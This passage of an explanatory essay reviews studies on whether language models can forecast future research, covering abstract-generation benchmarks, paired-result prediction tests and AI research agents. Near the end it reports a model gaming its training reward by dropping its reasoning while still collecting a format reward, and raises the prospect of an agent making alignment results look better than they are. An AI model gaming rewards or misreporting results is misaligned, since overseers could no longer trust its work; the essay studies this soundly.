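| Model | Perplexity, all words | Perplexity, content words | Overlap with real abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, all earlier years | 22.8 | 102.0 | 16.2 |
| No correction, last two years | 21.5 | 94.4 | 19.7 |
| No correction, last three years | 21.1 | 92.1 | 19.0 |
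| Word frequencies | 20.2 | 87.7 | 20.0 |
| Word contexts | 23.2 | 102.1 | 18.2 |
| Final version | 19.8 | 82.4 | 20.1 |

Content words exclude common words such as "the". The overlap column compares each of 100 generated abstracts with the most similar real one, and higher is better. The final version did best on every measure. On content words, about half of its advantage over the model trained on all years comes from dropping the old abstracts. It used about 0.16 fewer bits per content word than the model trained on the last three years.

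NLP researchers also rated generated abstracts without knowing which model had written them. They judged the method new in 50% of the final version's abstracts and 25% of those from the model trained on all years. They judged the topic new in 33% and 8% respectively, and the research problem new in 17% for both models. Li and Flanigan report ratings of 100 abstracts per model, but every score for these two models is a multiple of one twelfth, so the sample may have been much smaller.

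In these ratings, "new" meant only that an abstract resembled recent research. Li and Flanigan write that the model can't generate a completely new topic, problem or method. Their sample abstract from the final version describes using word embeddings, a technique already popular several years before 2021, to find relations between named entities. It also reports beating the best existing methods "by a large margin", though nobody had run the experiment. The model had become better at predicting the vocabulary and fashions of later abstracts, which helps forecast text but doesn't produce new results.

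### Guessing what researchers will work on

More recent benchmarks use much stronger models. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model receives the papers on a topic up to a certain month and makes five forecasts. The experimenters compare the forecasts with papers on the topic from the next three months, which the model isn't given. A vague forecast may resemble several later papers, and the benchmark doesn't assess whether an idea has scientific value.

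In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of tests from 98,000 AI papers. In one, they forecast how the share of papers on each of 202 topics would change from one year to the next. Extending past trends in a straight line explained 15% of the variation, and a method based on authors' citation records explained 17%. They tried only simple methods like these, so a language model might do better.

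Researchers tested whether language models could write the title and abstract of a real future paper, given the earlier papers that had influenced it most. The test covered 52,836 papers from October 2024 to September 2025. Another model rated each attempt from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real abstract, and its ratings agreed with expert rankings about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

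| Text compared with the real abstract | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random paper from the same field | 1.3 |
| One of the influential earlier papers | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o's prediction | 4.7 |
| GPT-5's prediction | 5.6 |
| GPT-5's prediction, with access to the earlier literature | 5.9 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.0 |

Leakage from training seems to have mattered little, since some of the models had training cutoffs after the test period began but scored no higher than GPT-5. The prompts leaked more information, because they listed the influences on a paper that nobody had written yet. Someone asking for research from 2031 won't have such a list. When Ajith and colleagues gave models only the authors' names and asked which earlier papers would influence those authors' next paper, at most about 7% of the top choices were right.

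Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, gave models a research question and up to five earlier papers, and asked for a proposal. They scored each proposal by its closest match among machine learning papers from the following year. Training on papers from 2024 raised one Qwen model's score from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100 on 819 test cases from 2025. But before this training, the model already scored 62.6 when given only the question. The questions came from the later papers, so human researchers had already made one of the most important choices, which was what to ask.

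Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of the trained model's proposals with proposals derived from real papers. They preferred the model's 25 times and the papers' 25 times, with 10 ties. This is a good result for the model, but the three judges of each pair rarely all agreed, and they judged plans rather than results. Wang and colleagues also warn that their score favours mainstream work and doesn't measure correctness. An original idea that nobody pursued the next year would score badly even if it was right.

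These tests cover at most about a year, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would work for longer or more disruptive changes in research. In a test closer to a long request, Ajith and colleagues had models generate a year of papers day by day, adding each one to the literature available for the next. Over six runs, the generated papers were less varied than real ones from the same period. They also became less novel over time, mainly because they increasingly resembled earlier generated papers. This is a bad sign for asking models like these for decades of research, where each year's work must go beyond the last.

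### Choosing the likelier of two results

Models have done better when choosing between two possible results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts from 2023 and had neuroscientists write a second version of each that changed the main result, for example by replacing "increases" with "decreases", but kept the background and methods. A model's answer was the version whose wording it predicted better.

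Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of AI research ideas to predict which idea in a pair would win on more benchmarks. They let it consult papers published before its cutoff. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did something similar with models of only 8 billion parameters, comparing ideas on one benchmark at a time.

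| Test | Cases | Models correct | Experts correct | Main protection against leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 200 | 81.4% (average) | 63.4% | Checks for memorised abstracts |
| Wen and colleagues, all pairs | 1,585 | 77% | not tested | One or both ideas published after the cutoff |
| Wen and colleagues, NLP pairs | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% | Same |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | not tested | Ideas never released online |
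| Mule and colleagues, NLP | 869 | 77.1% | not tested | No idea in both training and test |
| Mule and colleagues, other fields | 705 | 49.1% | not tested | Results from 2024 or later |

The percentages aren't all comparable. Wen and Mule asked each question twice, reversing the order of the ideas the second time, and counted the answer as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25%, while one that guessed once and stuck with the same idea would score 50%.

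The neuroscience result has the best human comparison, with 171 experts. Even answers from the top fifth for self-rated expertise were right only 66.2% of the time. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on those from early 2023. A small model they trained without the test abstracts or any preprints also beat the experts. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation, which is encouraging for people who want to use a pure predictor.

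But the researchers who wrote the original abstracts knew the results, so their descriptions of the background may contain hints. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, which shows that they used the rest of the abstract, but not whether they used the science or the hints. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up on the same benchmark, models trained on text in reverse order also did very well. Learning general patterns in scientific text therefore seems to be enough for this task, without anything like a researcher's reasoning from methods to results.

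The 77% in Wen and colleagues' main test is strong evidence that a model can learn to pick better ideas, since untrained GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. The evidence that the system beats experts is much weaker. It got 29 of 45 pairs right (64%), and the experts' majority vote got 22 (49%). Each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the human score to 60%.

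The 33 pairs of unpublished ideas are the cleanest test, because no model could have trained on them. The system got 21 right, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues tested the system against many superficial cues, for instance by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and found it fairly robust. They say they still can't rule out that it relies on a superficial cue.

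In the main test by Mule and colleagues, which used papers from the same years as the training data, the best small model beat GPT-5 by 16 percentage points. On newer results from other fields, the best small model scored only 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. One version trained to explain its choices could evidently pick the better idea without a good explanation, since it often gave recency as the reason even though the descriptions contained no dates.

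### Writing a result nobody has found

In one case from *PreScience*, GPT-5's prediction came very close to a real paper from September 2025. The paper describes a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates whether a question can be answered from a given text. GPT-5 had access only to earlier literature, the paper's author list and its main influences. It wrote an abstract about "Answerability Directions" that scored 9 out of 10, predicting the central idea and a similar experiment. The abstract also reported that the method made the model invent fewer answers, but GPT-5 hadn't tested this.

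A real paper's result is evidence because it comes from an experiment, whereas a predicted paper's result comes from the model's expectations about papers. Suppose an idea has a one in five chance of working, and researchers will publish it only if it works. Every real paper about the idea would report success, so a perfect predictor asked for that paper would always predict success, even though the idea has a four in five chance of failing in our world.

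To do better, the model has to find out whether the idea works. For a theorem, the answer follows from things already known, but the model would have to derive it, as a mathematician would. For an experiment, the answer may depend on facts that aren't in any text. Unless the model can simulate the system accurately or find some shortcut, as AlphaFold does for protein shapes, someone has to run the experiment.

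Choosing between two results avoids most of this work because somebody else has already narrowed the possibilities to two. Suppose a finished piece of research depends on twenty independent choices, each between two options, and a model makes each one correctly 77% of the time. It gets all twenty right with probability

0.77²⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Real choices aren't independent, and a researcher can go back and correct a mistake. But she does this by testing her work, and a model that only predicts the final paper doesn't test anything. In real research, nobody gives her two options to choose between at each step, either.

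Models have clearly shown one of the three abilities, choosing the likelier of two published results. They can guess topics and ideas to some extent, at least up to a year ahead and with help from the real paper's question or references. None of these tests shows a model writing a sound new result just by predicting the document that would contain it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) also suggests that skill at scientific reasoning isn't enough for forecasting discoveries. It tests models on discoveries published after their cutoff and uses a second model to check the answers for names the first model shouldn't know. This check would catch a model that named a later system, but not one that described the system without naming it.

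### Giving the research to AI agents

Developers have increasingly taken the more direct route of giving research tasks to AI agents, systems in which a model plans the work, runs code and uses the results to decide what to do next. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, from 2026, apply this approach to alignment research.

Wang and colleagues tested two of their model's proposals by giving them to a coding agent, with minor human help. One was to have a language model try several kinds of reasoning on a problem and choose the answer on which they agreed. This improved accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 4.17%. The other, a way to combine several trained models into one, also improved on existing methods. Both proposals had scored highly for similarity to later papers, so we can't tell from these results how many of the model's proposals would work. Wen and colleagues mention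 a fully AI-generated paper that passed peer review at a workshop. It was one of three papers picked by hand from 256 candidates, and the only one of the three that reviewers accepted.

These successes are modest, but unlike a predictor, an agent can learn from failed experiments. If a proposed method scores badly, the agent can try something else, and people can rerun its code. A predictor asked for a paper from 2031 would need to be able to do the same research to get the result right. If a model has that ability, it seems better to use it now, with real experiments. People then don't have to invent a future or wonder whether the model has inferred that a malign author wrote the paper.

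This removes much of the case for asking a predictor for finished research, but not the reason people wanted predictors, which was to get useful work from a system without goals. Training an agent to succeed at tasks may teach it to get its reward in ways nobody intended. Mule and colleagues saw a harmless example when they rewarded a model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. The model stopped writing reasoning but kept collecting the reward for format. When they penalised short responses, it repeated the same few sentences before answering. This was easy to spot, but it could be much harder to detect that an agent had made an alignment result look better than it was. It is also unclear how much safer prediction would be, because a capable predictor might produce the research a malign AI would write.

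Prediction may still be useful for deciding which experiments to run. The unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' test took researchers an average of 103 hours each to implement. If a laboratory can try only one of two ideas, a system would pick the better one 64% of the time at that level of accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The gain is small, but making a prediction takes almost no time compared with implementing an idea.

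Luo and colleagues warn that scientists might abandon studies because a model predicts a different result, including when the model has learned an error from the literature. This seems a particular risk in alignment if the solution is unlike earlier work. A laboratory could reduce the risk by reserving some experiments for ideas the model rates poorly, which would also show how often the model is wrong.
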